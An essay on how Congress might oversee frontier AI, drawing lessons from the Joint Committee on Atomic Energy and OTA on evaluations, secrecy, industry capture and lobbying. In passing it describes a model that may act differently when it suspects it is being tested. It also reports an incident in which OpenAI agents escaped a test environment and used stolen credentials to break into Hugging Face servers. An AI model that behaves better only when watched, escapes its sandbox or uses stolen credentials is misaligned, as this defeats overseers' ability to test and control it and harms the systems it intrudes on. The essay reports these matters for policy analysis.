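An assessment usually began with a letter from the chairman of a congressional committee. OTA's staff then drew up a proposal setting out the study's scope, cost and schedule, and submitted it to the Technology Assessment Board. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, some in-depth studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so approving one left less money for others.

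After the Board approved a study, a project director and a few analysts recruited an advisory panel from universities, companies, interest groups and sometimes state governments. The panel met at intervals to tell the analysts what they had missed or misunderstood. Its members did not write the report and did not have to agree with it. Contractors, many of them academics, wrote papers on parts of the subject that the staff did not know well. The analysts then drafted the report, sent it to the panel and outside reviewers, and revised it in response to their comments. The final report gave Congress options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could have a summary.

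The accuracy of the polygraph, or lie detector, is a good example of a question this method suits. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) mentions it among the subjects OTA studied. OTA could not test volunteers itself, so it had to judge experiments that others had run. This is difficult because a single accuracy figure is of little use to a legislator.

Suppose a polygraph catches nine in ten liars and wrongly flags one in ten truthful people. If the police test 100 suspects, 25 of them guilty, it will flag about 22 or 23 of the guilty and 7 or 8 of the innocent, so about three-quarters of the people it flags are lying. If an agency uses the same machine to screen 1,000 employees, ten of whom are hiding something, it will flag nine of those ten and 99 of the 990 who are telling the truth, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent. Both sides at a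 hearing could truthfully call the machine "90 per cent accurate". A member of Congress who knows to ask how many of the people tested are lying can see the problem without having studied any experiments.

Like the Joint Committee, which called witnesses who disagreed, OTA put experts with opposing views on its panels. But OTA's experts argued in a meeting room over months, with analysts present who could ask both sides for their evidence. I think this made OTA better than the Joint Committee at working out which expert to believe, and that Borden and McMahon would have benefited from a draft that both Teller and Oppenheimer had to criticise.

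But the method depended on evidence that someone had already gathered and was willing to share. When the important experiments had not been done, or a company or agency withheld the results, OTA could report the gap but had no way to fill it.

### Why reading an AI evaluation takes expertise

Much of what a legislature would want to know about frontier AI comes from evaluations, and their results are as easy to misread as a polygraph's. Suppose a company tells a committee that its new model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises. The testers may have given the model one attempt at each exercise or fifty. They may have let it use a programmer's tools, or only type an answer. If the exercises and their solutions were on the internet, its training data may have included them. The filters that block dangerous requests may have been on, which would change what the score means.

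Several of these choices lower the score. A determined criminal will give the model more attempts and build better tools than a tester with a week to spare, so the test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. A committee worried about misuse wants to know the most it can do. Testers try to get closer to that by working hard to bring out the model's abilities, and readers who don't know whether they did can't tell if a low score is reassuring.

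Another problem with tests of behaviour is that the model may notice that the test looks staged. In an alignment evaluation, testers give a model the chance to do something its developers or users would not want, such as using a password without permission, and watch what it does. A hypothetical model might consider, in 96 per cent of cases, that it could be in such an evaluation.

People sometimes behave better when they think someone is watching, and a model may do the same. If so, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The 96 per cent figure alone would not show whether the model had behaved better because it suspected a test. A model could suspect a test and act as it would have anyway, or it could have the same suspicion in ordinary use, in which case the test would resemble ordinary use fairly well.

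Such a figure would leave the testers with very few cases to compare. If they ran 500, the model would show no sign of suspicion in only about 20. If the model misbehaves in one of every hundred cases when it suspects nothing, the testers would see no misbehavior in those 20 about four times in five.

Without running a model, a committee's staff could ask how the testers knew what the model was considering, whether it could have had the suspicion without showing it, how often the same suspicion turns up when real customers use the model, and whether the testers removed the clues that gave the test away and tried again. But staff need to know enough to think of these questions, and Congress is short of such people. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that staff come to him saying that their boss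 "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Where staff lack the knowledge, briefings from AI companies tend to supply it, and outside fellowships, some with industry links, partly make up for the shortage.

### Who can test frontier models, and what Congress could ask of them

The UK AI Security Institute is the best placed of the outside testers. The British government set it up in 2023, inside its science and technology department, and exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete with AI companies for staff. The Joint Committee's freedom to set its own salaries served the same purpose, though the gap between public and private pay was far smaller then. The institute's own technical staff have tested models before their release, under agreements with the companies. The institute answers to British ministers, so Congress cannot order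 it to run a test, though it can read what the institute publishes and invite its staff to testify.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. Because CAISI is a federal agency, Congress has the same means of influence over it that the Joint Committee had over the AEC. Congress can set its budget, require it by law to report and call its director to a hearing. Congress could also tell CAISI to lend staff to a committee, as the 1946 Act allowed for atomic energy.

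METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, is independent of both governments. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Congress could hire METR as a contractor, much as OTA hired academics, or call its researchers as witnesses. But METR relies on the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and its agreements with them can limit what it can say.

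A congressional body without a laboratory could still learn a good deal from these three. It could require the full method along with the score, including how many attempts the testers allowed and whether the safeguards were on. It could ask whether the company released the version they tested, since a company may keep training a model after handing it over. It could also ask what the testers wanted to try but could not, because they ran out of time or the company refused. The Joint Committee asked a similar question of the AEC's safety panel, whose members had said in 1956 that they lacked the information to be sure.

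Congress could also ask two testers, such as CAISI and METR, to examine the same claim separately. This would cost little compared with what the companies spend. If the testers disagreed, members would know where to look, as they did when generals gave conflicting estimates in the 1950s. If both found the same thing, members could trust the finding more than a company's own account, though two teams using similar tests could make the same mistake.

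Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that Congress will not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but he told Transformer that it could still employ people who know far more than the average legislator. He said members need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told". The people who visited Europe in 1960 filled that role partly by going to see for themselves. For AI, the equivalent would be for committee staff to sit with CAISI's testers as they worked on an unreleased model, and to see the results before the company summarised them. Neither the staff nor the testers could do that if the company withheld the model.

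## What secrecy protected and what it cost Congress

Governments and companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold what they know. Senator Vandenberg's answer in 1945 was to let a small group of legislators see it. The full case for such a committee has four steps:

- Some facts would help an enemy, so officials must keep them secret.
- A secret is safer with fewer people, so only a few members of Congress should have it.
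- Those few members will find out what matters.
- Because they know, Congress as a whole will make well-informed decisions.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, a committee can keep every secret but learn very little, or learn a great deal but tell no one.

### What the law kept secret

In the 1946 Act, Congress defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. Restricted Data was secret because of its subject, whereas most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document. In principle, a university physicist who worked out a better way to separate uranium could create Restricted Data without seeing a classified paper.

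The category included some facts that were far more dangerous than others. A bomb design could save a hostile government years of work. The number of bombs in storage would not help anyone build one, though an enemy might use it to estimate how much damage the United States could do. Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, objected to much of the secrecy, but he accepted that officials usually had to classify the technical details of military projects. He thought they could often describe a project in general terms after some time, and that this would be enough for a policy debate.

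Officials were not always consistent about which facts were dangerous. In 1971 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird published charts of American missile numbers in a public report. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) describes how the government later blacked out those numbers, then restored them in September 2006 after an appeal. The redaction can hardly have protected anything, since anyone could look up the 1971 report.

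In 1954 Congress also let the Joint Committee classify information that originated within the committee, using the executive branch's standards. A sensible reason for this was that a staff memorandum about weapons could be dangerous even if its author had copied nothing from the AEC. But the Congressional Research Service concluded that the power also strengthened the committee by keeping its information from other committees. The power did not help the committee release information, because it did not extend to declassifying the AEC's work.

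### The size of the stockpile, 1949

On 31 January 1949 Brien McMahon, who had just returned as the Joint Committee's chairman, gave a speech to the Economic Club of Detroit. He asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and admitted he did not know. He said only the AEC's commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) is about this speech, a copy of which ended up in McMahon's FBI file.

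McMahon, the committee's chairman, had belonged to it since its creation and had largely written the law that entitled it to be "fully and currently informed". More than two years after that law took effect, he did not know how many bombs the programme had produced, either because the AEC had withheld the number or because the committee had not pressed for it.

A legislator voting on money for plutonium plants needs to know roughly how many bombs the country has. More plants were urgent if it had five, but if it had five hundred, the money might have done more good elsewhere. Publishing a small number would have shown the Soviet Union how weak the American arsenal was. That was a reason to keep the number from the public, but it did not justify keeping it from the committee's chairman, McMahon, who had not decided whether the public should know. The government first officially revealed the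 current size of the arsenal on 3 May 2010.

The committee learned more as it became more assertive. It would have had trouble following the generals' conflicting requests for warheads in 1956 and 1957 without some idea of how many the military already had.

### Symington looks for the weapons

Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, sat on the Senate Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. In the early 1970s the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the United States kept atomic weapons overseas. He then sought a seat on the Joint Committee and got one in 1971. According to a newspaper account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he had served on Armed Services for eighteen years without knowing how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were, or how the Pentagon bought them.

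That spring he travelled to Europe with Senator John Pastore, another member of the Joint Committee. Two years later he told a closed hearing that he had learned more about American forces in Europe on that six-day trip than in all his years on Armed Services (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology*, 1973).

Symington's experience is good evidence that Joint Committee members were well informed by the 1970s, but it also shows that the arrangement shut out others who needed the same facts. He told the hearing that the Armed Services Committee needed to know more to judge manpower and weapons, and that the Foreign Relations Committee needed to know more about American commitments to other countries. He hoped to publish all the testimony that would not help a possible enemy.

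The AEC removed what it considered classified from the transcript, and by July the rest was in libraries. The published version said that the United States had deployed "some tens of thousands" of nuclear weapons, with a total explosive force equal to several billion tons of TNT. All the conventional bombs dropped on Europe and the Far East in the Second World War came to 0.04 percent of that. It also said that the country had 450 Minuteman II missiles and 550 Minuteman IIIs, and that each Minuteman III carried three warheads. It did not include the exact total or the accuracy of the missiles. In one calculation, Major General Edward Giller of the AEC multiplied 31 Poseidon submarines by 16 launch tubes and by a third number, which the AEC deleted.

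Symington's "tens of thousands" was about as precise as the answer McMahon had wanted in 1949. It suggests that much of what other committees needed was not very dangerous to publish. A senator can decide how many troops to keep in Germany without knowing a warhead's exact power, but not very well without knowing that there are thousands of warheads nearby. The AEC chose the deletions, however, so the agency under oversight decided what everyone outside the committee could read. (OTA ran into a similar difficulty in the 1980s, when chapters of a missile-defence study stayed classified.)

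### What the rest of Congress had to take on trust

Ramey recalled that in 1958, when Congress debated its new power to block military atomic agreements with allies, House members asked how they would learn about problems in these agreements. Joint Committee members promised to report as fully as security permitted. A representative who suspected that a report left out something important could not have checked, and so would have had no good basis for voting to block the agreement.

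Green and Rosenthal found that few members of Congress outside the Joint Committee knew much about the atomic programme or took a strong interest in it. Members relied on the committee's judgement somewhat more than on that of other committees. They also saw fewer alternatives, since both chambers received the same bill. The committee and the executive branch settled many important questions by negotiation, before Congress or the public could debate them.

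Secrecy explains only part of this. Most members probably would not have read about reactor design or weapons custody even if they had been free to, and the Congressional Research Service thinks their lack of interest helped the Joint Committee get its way. But secrecy also stopped the few who were curious. Symington had a strong interest in the subject and sat on two powerful committees, yet he still had to join the Joint Committee to learn about it.

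The 9/11 Commission was interested in the Joint Committee as a model, but it warned that secrecy "can also harm oversight". It wanted Congress to publish its total spending on intelligence, a figure similar in kind to the size of the stockpile. Voters can learn from a total whether a programme is growing without learning how any part of it works.

### Fallout in public, 1957 and 1959

The Joint Committee was much more open about radioactive fallout than about weapons, and it published its 1957 hearings on fallout. Fallout was easier to discuss because people could argue about how much radioactive material had reached the ground, and what it would do to their children, without describing the bomb that produced it.

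The Defense Department had classified its report on fallout as confidential. The report found that radioactive debris was landing faster than the AEC had forecast, which made it more dangerous because it had less time to lose its radioactivity before it landed. After long discussions with the committee's staff, the department agreed to declassify the report, but then tried to keep it confidential. It said the AEC needed time to review the findings, although an AEC commissioner had had a copy since December 1958. Senator Anderson made the findings public in March 1959.

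In this case the committee's access to secrets helped the public. Without it, the committee might never have known that the report existed, and could not have argued with the Defense Department about whether it needed to be secret. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) later wrote that it did much of its work in closed session because of the security requirements in the law, but that most of its recent hearings had been public. A small committee that can see secrets can still publish some of what it learns, if its chairman wants to and is willing to spend months arguing about it.

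### Who leaked

Anderson released the fallout findings after a New York newspaper ran a front-page story about Argus, a high-altitude nuclear test that the Soviet Union had apparently failed to detect. The test had been classified until then. Ramey thought the Defense Department had invited the charge that it leaked evidence that nuclear tests were hard to detect, which suited opponents of a test ban, while withholding evidence that fallout was worse than expected.

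Something similar happened over American weapons in Europe. On 2 February 1960 the committee met executive branch officials in closed session to discuss who controlled them. A well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning, and President Eisenhower discussed the subject that day. Anderson's reply was restrained, presumably for security and diplomatic reasons, Ramey wrote. More stories followed. Officials then let reporters tour a missile base in England and photograph the "two-key" system, which the Defense Department still classified as secret. The department dropped the classification only after the committee asked about it.

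Ramey worked for the committee, so he is not the best witness on whether its members leaked. But his examples show that limiting a secret to a few members of Congress protects it only if the executive branch keeps it too. They also show that secrecy can make a debate one-sided, because an official who leaked could choose which facts reached the public, while a senator who obeyed the rules could not respond by disclosing the rest.

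### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

AI companies now have secrets that raise some of the same problems. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not immediately threaten the public, and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

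The reasons for secrecy are at least as strong here as they were for the bomb. A government that stole a bomb design still needed plutonium, but someone who learned how to break a widely used code might need only computers. Organisations also need time to replace the old systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

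The secret may not last that long, however. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but if they did, a third laboratory might find them too. They also pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. It is therefore important for Congress to learn enough to act while secrecy still gives it time.

The public had to interpret official warnings that seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two government notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, which it issued alone, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Caputo, Pantazi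 and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Both notices could be right, because a weakness might be harmless to someone buying shoes online this week and serious for a government that needs its messages to stay secret for thirty years. But people outside the companies and the agencies they briefed, including any member of Congress who has not had a briefing, can only guess whether this is the case.

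A committee with the Joint Committee's right to information could have demanded whatever the companies told the NSA. It could have found out why the agencies described the threat differently, and how long the companies waited before reporting it. The companies said they reported it "promptly", but outsiders cannot check that without the dates. The committee would still have missed any weakness that a company had not reported.

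### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Companies also keep commercial secrets, such as training methods that a competitor could copy. No government agency decides when these secrets stop being sensitive. Trade-secret law protects some of them, but a company largely writes its own rules about what staff may share, and it can fire staff who break them.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical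 contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told reporters that it had not abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

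The researchers gave a different account. Korbak, whose job included communicating with METR, said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he did so. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to the letter, Wang had received the email access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, but it had not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that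 might be harder to monitor.

OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing private emails or technical secrets, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version being believed. The company may also have used its confidentiality rules to remove people who had been too open with outsiders. The public statements alone don't rule out either explanation.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, the way it did so could make other employees more cautious with outside testers. The researchers said their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed, and asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give independent evaluators continuing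 access like an employee's.

Congressional overseers often learn about problems from insiders. In the Fermi reactor dispute, the insider was Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, and Strauss could not dismiss him for talking to the Joint Committee. An employee who took similar doubts about an AI model to a committee might be fired unless the law protected them.

### Sorting the facts by audience

Many of these disputes treated a subject as either secret or public, when parts of it could safely have gone to different people. The useful test for a legislature is what a person needs in order to do their job. Voters need to know that a problem exists and how serious it is, while members voting on a law need to know how large it is and what a solution would cost. Someone has to examine the underlying evidence, but a few members and their security-cleared staff can do that. For frontier AI, the division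 might look like this:

| Subject | Public | All members of Congress | A few members and cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in encryption | That they exist, how serious they are, and what users should do | Which government systems must change, by when and at what cost | The algorithms, the methods of attack, and the dates of discovery and reporting |
| Tests of unreleased models | Which dangers the testers looked for, and whether a company refused them anything | The main results, how hard the testers tried, and the planned release date | Instructions that get past a model's safeguards |
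| Incidents inside companies | How many there were, what kind, and whether they harmed anyone | A full account without technical details that would help an attacker | Security holes that nobody has fixed |
| Dismissals over confidential information | The company's rules on talking to outside testers | Whether an independent inquiry supported the company | Personnel files, emails and technical evidence |

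The hardest question is who in Congress should see the results of tests on unreleased models. Companies could fairly object that results shared with hundreds of members and their staff might reach competitors or investors. But the members who need the results most may sit on committees that a small AI panel would leave out, as Symington did, so a closed briefing for any member who asks seems a reasonable compromise. A company would have much less reason to object once it had released the model.

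Congress would also have to decide who determines what stays secret. The AEC chose what to delete from Symington's hearing, and the Defense Department kept its label on the fallout report until the committee's staff objected. An AI company would have a stronger incentive to restrict too much, since embarrassing facts could drive away customers. A committee could require the company or agency to justify each restriction in writing and set an end date. Restrictions on the encryption weaknesses would have to last beyond the day everyone finishes switching to the new standards, because an attacker might still exploit the weaknesses to read messages recorded years earlier.

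## Whether the Joint Committee was captured by the industry it oversaw

When one committee sees most of the evidence, outsiders have trouble telling whether it judges that evidence fairly. Until the 1970s few people outside the Joint Committee knew enough about the atomic programme to say whether its members had grown too close to the people who ran it. By 1976 critics were saying that they had, and Congress abolished the committee the next year.

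Political scientists say an overseer has been captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. This can happen without bribes, because a legislator may want campaign money or a later job, or may spend so much time with an industry's executives that their problems start to seem more real than anyone else's.

Other motives can produce the same votes, however. Suppose a senator on the committee votes for a reactor that the President thinks is too expensive. Any of these might explain it:

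- The company that would build the reactor wants the contract, and the senator wants to please the company. This is capture.
- The senator believes nuclear power will be good for the country, and would vote the same way if every company opposed the project.
- The reactor would employ two thousand people in the senator's home state.
- Everything the senator has heard about the reactor's cost and safety came from people who want to build it.

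Each motive needs a different remedy. Limits on donations would not influence a sincere believer, who needs colleagues willing to disagree, and independent experts would not change the mind of a senator with two thousand jobs at stake. The best evidence of members' motives comes from occasions when those motives conflicted.

The charge of capture is also unclear, because it could mean that the committee served the agency it oversaw, the AEC, or that it served private companies. In 1946 the government owned the whole atomic enterprise, so there was no separate nuclear power industry for the committee to oversee. Private companies worked for the AEC as contractors and began to own reactors only after the 1954 Act.

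### The committee's sense of mission

Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the Joint Committee was "its positive sense of mission". According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's members shared a belief in nuclear power and worked for specific policies to advance it. From late 1949, when the campaign for the hydrogen bomb began, the committee pressed a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand its programmes. From 1955 it also tried to speed up civilian nuclear power.

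In its early years the committee also defended the AEC against others in Congress, particularly the House Appropriations Committee, which observers said regarded it as an "irresponsible newcomer". In one budget fight, the Joint Committee kept the Senate in session until dawn, a day before Congress planned to adjourn, and so won a compromise the AEC could accept.

That could look like capture by the agency, but the committee often wanted a larger atomic energy programme than the AEC or the President did. It rejected budget ceilings that ruled out programmes it favoured, and it wrote some projects into law over the executive branch's objections. An agency that controlled its overseer would not normally need its overseer to push it to expand, although some AEC officials may have been glad to have Congress order what the President's budget staff had turned down.

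Green and Rosenthal concluded that without the committee the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. They did not treat this as a criticism, but it means the committee was partly responsible for the programme it was supposed to examine. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that members and AEC commissioners had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which of them decided what. Power Magazine, which covers the electricity industry, calls the committee's role a major mistake for the same reason.

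A committee member who had spent ten years demanding more reactors would have found it awkward to announce that some of them were unsafe, even if no company had ever done them a favour.

### Price-Anderson and the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best evidence that companies got what they wanted from the committee. It took its name from two committee members, Representative Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Anderson. A reactor's operator bought private insurance, and the government promised to pay damages beyond that coverage, up to a fixed limit. Above the limit the company owed nothing, so the victims of a very large accident would have had to ask Congress for the rest.

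The reactor industry's need for government help with insurance shows that the possible loss from an accident was very large or very uncertain, but not that an accident was likely, so it doesn't refute supporters' claims that reactors were safe. Suppose a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion. The average loss is only $10,000 a year, so a fair premium would be small. But an insurer with $100 million in reserves could not sell the policy, because it could not pay the claim. Insurers in the 1950s also had almost no accident record from which to estimate the odds.

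The limit on liability is harder to defend. It gave the people best able to prevent an accident less financial reason to do so. After any accident big enough to reach the limit, a company would owe the same amount whether its reactor was near a city or far from one, although an accident near a city could hurt many more people. Supporters could answer that without the limit there would have been no private reactors to regulate, and that probably satisfied a committee whose members wanted private reactors built.

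In 1957 the AEC also published WASH-740, a study of the damage that a major accident at a large nuclear power plant might do. Greater possible damage would strengthen both the case for keeping reactors away from cities and the companies' case that they could not build without protection. But such a study does not show how often to expect an accident.

The AEC had the study updated in 1964 and 1965 but did not publish the result. If it told the Joint Committee's members what the update had found, they too kept the findings from the public. If it did not tell them, it violated the committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" on the most important safety question in civilian nuclear power. Only the first case would suggest capture, and even then the members might have kept quiet because they believed in the programme.

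Price-Anderson was also less generous to the industry than it first appears, because Anderson used it to force the AEC to make its safety reviews public. A senator who only wanted to please the companies could have supported the liability provisions alone.

### Home states and Admiral Rickover

Green and Rosenthal expected each member to seek a share of the AEC's contracts for his state or district. But they found that geography seldom divided the committee, and they attributed this to its regional balance. Between 1947 and 1960, its members included eight from the Northeast, six from the Midwest, eight from the South, seven from the Mountain states and eight from the Pacific states.

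That is an even spread across regions but not by population, since the Mountain states had few people. According to the committee's membership list, five of the eighteen members in 1959 and 1960 came from New Mexico, Tennessee, Washington and Idaho, where fewer than one in twenty Americans lived. Those states had the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the Oak Ridge uranium plants, the Hanford plutonium works and the AEC's main reactor testing station.

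Home-state interests may therefore explain some of the committee's enthusiasm for growth. They may also explain why the members got along, because in an expanding programme nobody's state had to lose for another's to gain. But Anderson represented New Mexico, which depended on the AEC as much as any state, and he was the fiercest opponent its chairman had. (His quarrel with Strauss did not put Los Alamos at risk, so this is only moderately good evidence of independence.)

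Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, is a better candidate for having captured the committee. A political scientist writing in 1962 credited the committee with saving the Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine, from hostile senior officers in the Navy. Rickover therefore owed the committee a good deal, but by the early 1970s he also seems to have had power over it. When Symington joined, he was disturbed by Rickover's "most unbelievable influence" within the committee and by nuclear ship programmes costing billions of dollars, according to a 1973 newspaper account quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The Service's history also describes the committee's staff as seemingly closely allied with the people in the Navy promoting nuclear submarines.

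Symington had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, which competed with the Navy for money, so he was not a neutral witness. Rickover had no contracts or campaign money of his own to offer, but he had expert knowledge, a programme the members were proud of, and years to get to know them. An official can win over an overseer with those alone, and rules about donations or later employment would not prevent it.

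### What the committee's fights were about

Three of the Joint Committee's actions are the best reasons to doubt that it simply served the AEC or the industry. It demanded the AEC's safety reports in 1956 and released the fallout findings in 1959. It also encouraged unions to challenge the permit for the Fermi reactor, which a group of power companies wanted to build.

But some of the fights were mainly about who would make decisions, and a committee can fight an agency for more power while agreeing with it about how many reactors to build. Richard Baker, the Senate's historian, traced Anderson's bitterness towards Strauss to Anderson's determination that Congress take part in the work of executive agencies. The two men had also been at odds since 1953. Strauss had opposed a plan for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power producer, to sell electricity to AEC installations. He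 had also refused to defend Robert Oppenheimer when Senator Joseph McCarthy accused the physicist of disloyalty.

The safety reports and the fallout findings are stronger evidence because publishing them did not help the committee's mission, and anyone who wanted people to trust atomic energy had good reason to withhold them.

The calm that followed Strauss's departure in 1958 is harder to interpret. It could mean that the committee was captured, that the committee and the agency agreed, or that the agency had given in. The record of the next AEC chairman, John McCone, best fits the last explanation, since he supported the committee's programmes even against the President's budget policy. One encyclopedia of Congress says that for most of the committee's existence the AEC was in effect an "operating board" carrying out Congress's policy. If so, influence ran mostly from the committee to the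 AEC.

### The critics of the 1970s and the end of the committee

By 1970 electricity companies were ordering reactors in large numbers, and environmentalism had become a major political cause at almost the same time. Critics began to focus on the AEC's conflicting duties to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the AEC's regulatory work, the agency gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting commercial power.

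The Joint Committee had the same conflict, because it had pushed for commercial reactors and was also the main body in Congress that could ask whether the AEC was regulating them properly. It also resisted outside interference, so the officials planning the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 proposed moving only one of the AEC's jobs, setting radiation standards outside nuclear plants, to the new agency.

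Doubts were growing inside the committee. Some members wanted to broaden it into a joint committee on energy, and others resisted. In July 1974 Symington introduced a bill to ensure that the Senate got the nuclear information it needed to make decisions. Price's companion House bill went further, requiring the Joint Committee to report to both chambers. Two weeks after Symington's bill, the committee voted unanimously to put forward its own bill instead, according to a document in the Ford Library.

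*Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, gives evidence in the committee's favour. Nader opposed nuclear power and called Senator John Pastore its "leading booster" in the Senate for two decades. But he also reported that Pastore, as chairman in his final year, had invited testimony from four engineers who had just resigned over the dangers of nuclear power. Three had left General Electric, which built reactors, and one had left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nader had no reason to flatter Pastore, so his account is believable. By the time of the hearing, however, the committee had spent twenty years promoting civilian nuclear power.

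In 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigns for more accountable government, published *Stacking the Deck*, a 38-page study that called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Activists in both parties complained that the committee responded only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology abroad. The committee certainly promoted nuclear power aggressively, but the word "huckster" leaves open whether it did so for the companies or because its members believed in nuclear power.

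Congress dismantled the arrangement in stages. In 1974 a House committee on reorganisation, led by Richard Bolling of Missouri, recommended taking civilian nuclear power away from the Joint Committee. On 8 October the House gave its Interior Committee the job of reviewing non-military nuclear energy, including waste. That autumn President Ford also signed a law abolishing the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. These changes left the Joint Committee without an agency of its own to oversee and ended its near-monopoly in the House.

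In January 1977 the Democratic majority in the House stripped the Joint Committee of its power. The New York Times saw this as a sign that liberals were determined to slow down nuclear energy and pay more attention to public health, the environment and the spread of weapons. Congress formally abolished the committee on 5 August. It did not need proof that the industry had captured the committee to do so. The committee was built around one technology and had few defenders once the majority party lost its enthusiasm for that technology, and other committees had wanted jurisdiction over it for years.

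The evidence suggests that shared belief explains the committee's behaviour better than capture by industry. Members came from states that made it easy to support growth, and on weapons they depended on the AEC and the armed forces for their facts. There is much less evidence that they backed companies against their own judgement. The practical result may have been similar, because a committee of believers can miss a safety problem as easily as a captured one. But the remedy would have been different. The committee needed more members who arrived with doubts, as Symington did, before 1971, and stricter rules about money would probably have changed little.

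### Lobbying, briefings and fellowships in AI

AI companies did not need Congress to create their industry, and they have far more money to spend on lobbying than the early reactor builders did. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though not all of that concerned AI.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item from digi.no based on Financial Times reporting. Together they spent almost as much in those six months as in the whole of 2025. By the second quarter, Anthropic alone was outspending the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.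 Meta was still well ahead, spending $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and individual executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. That is thirty times what Anthropic and OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025, although the donors may not all have wanted the same policies.

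Spending on this scale shows how much the companies care about the outcome, but it is poor evidence that they are getting the one they want. A company confident of support in Congress would have less reason to triple its lobbying budget. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a further jump in spending in the third quarter to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the industry's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability".

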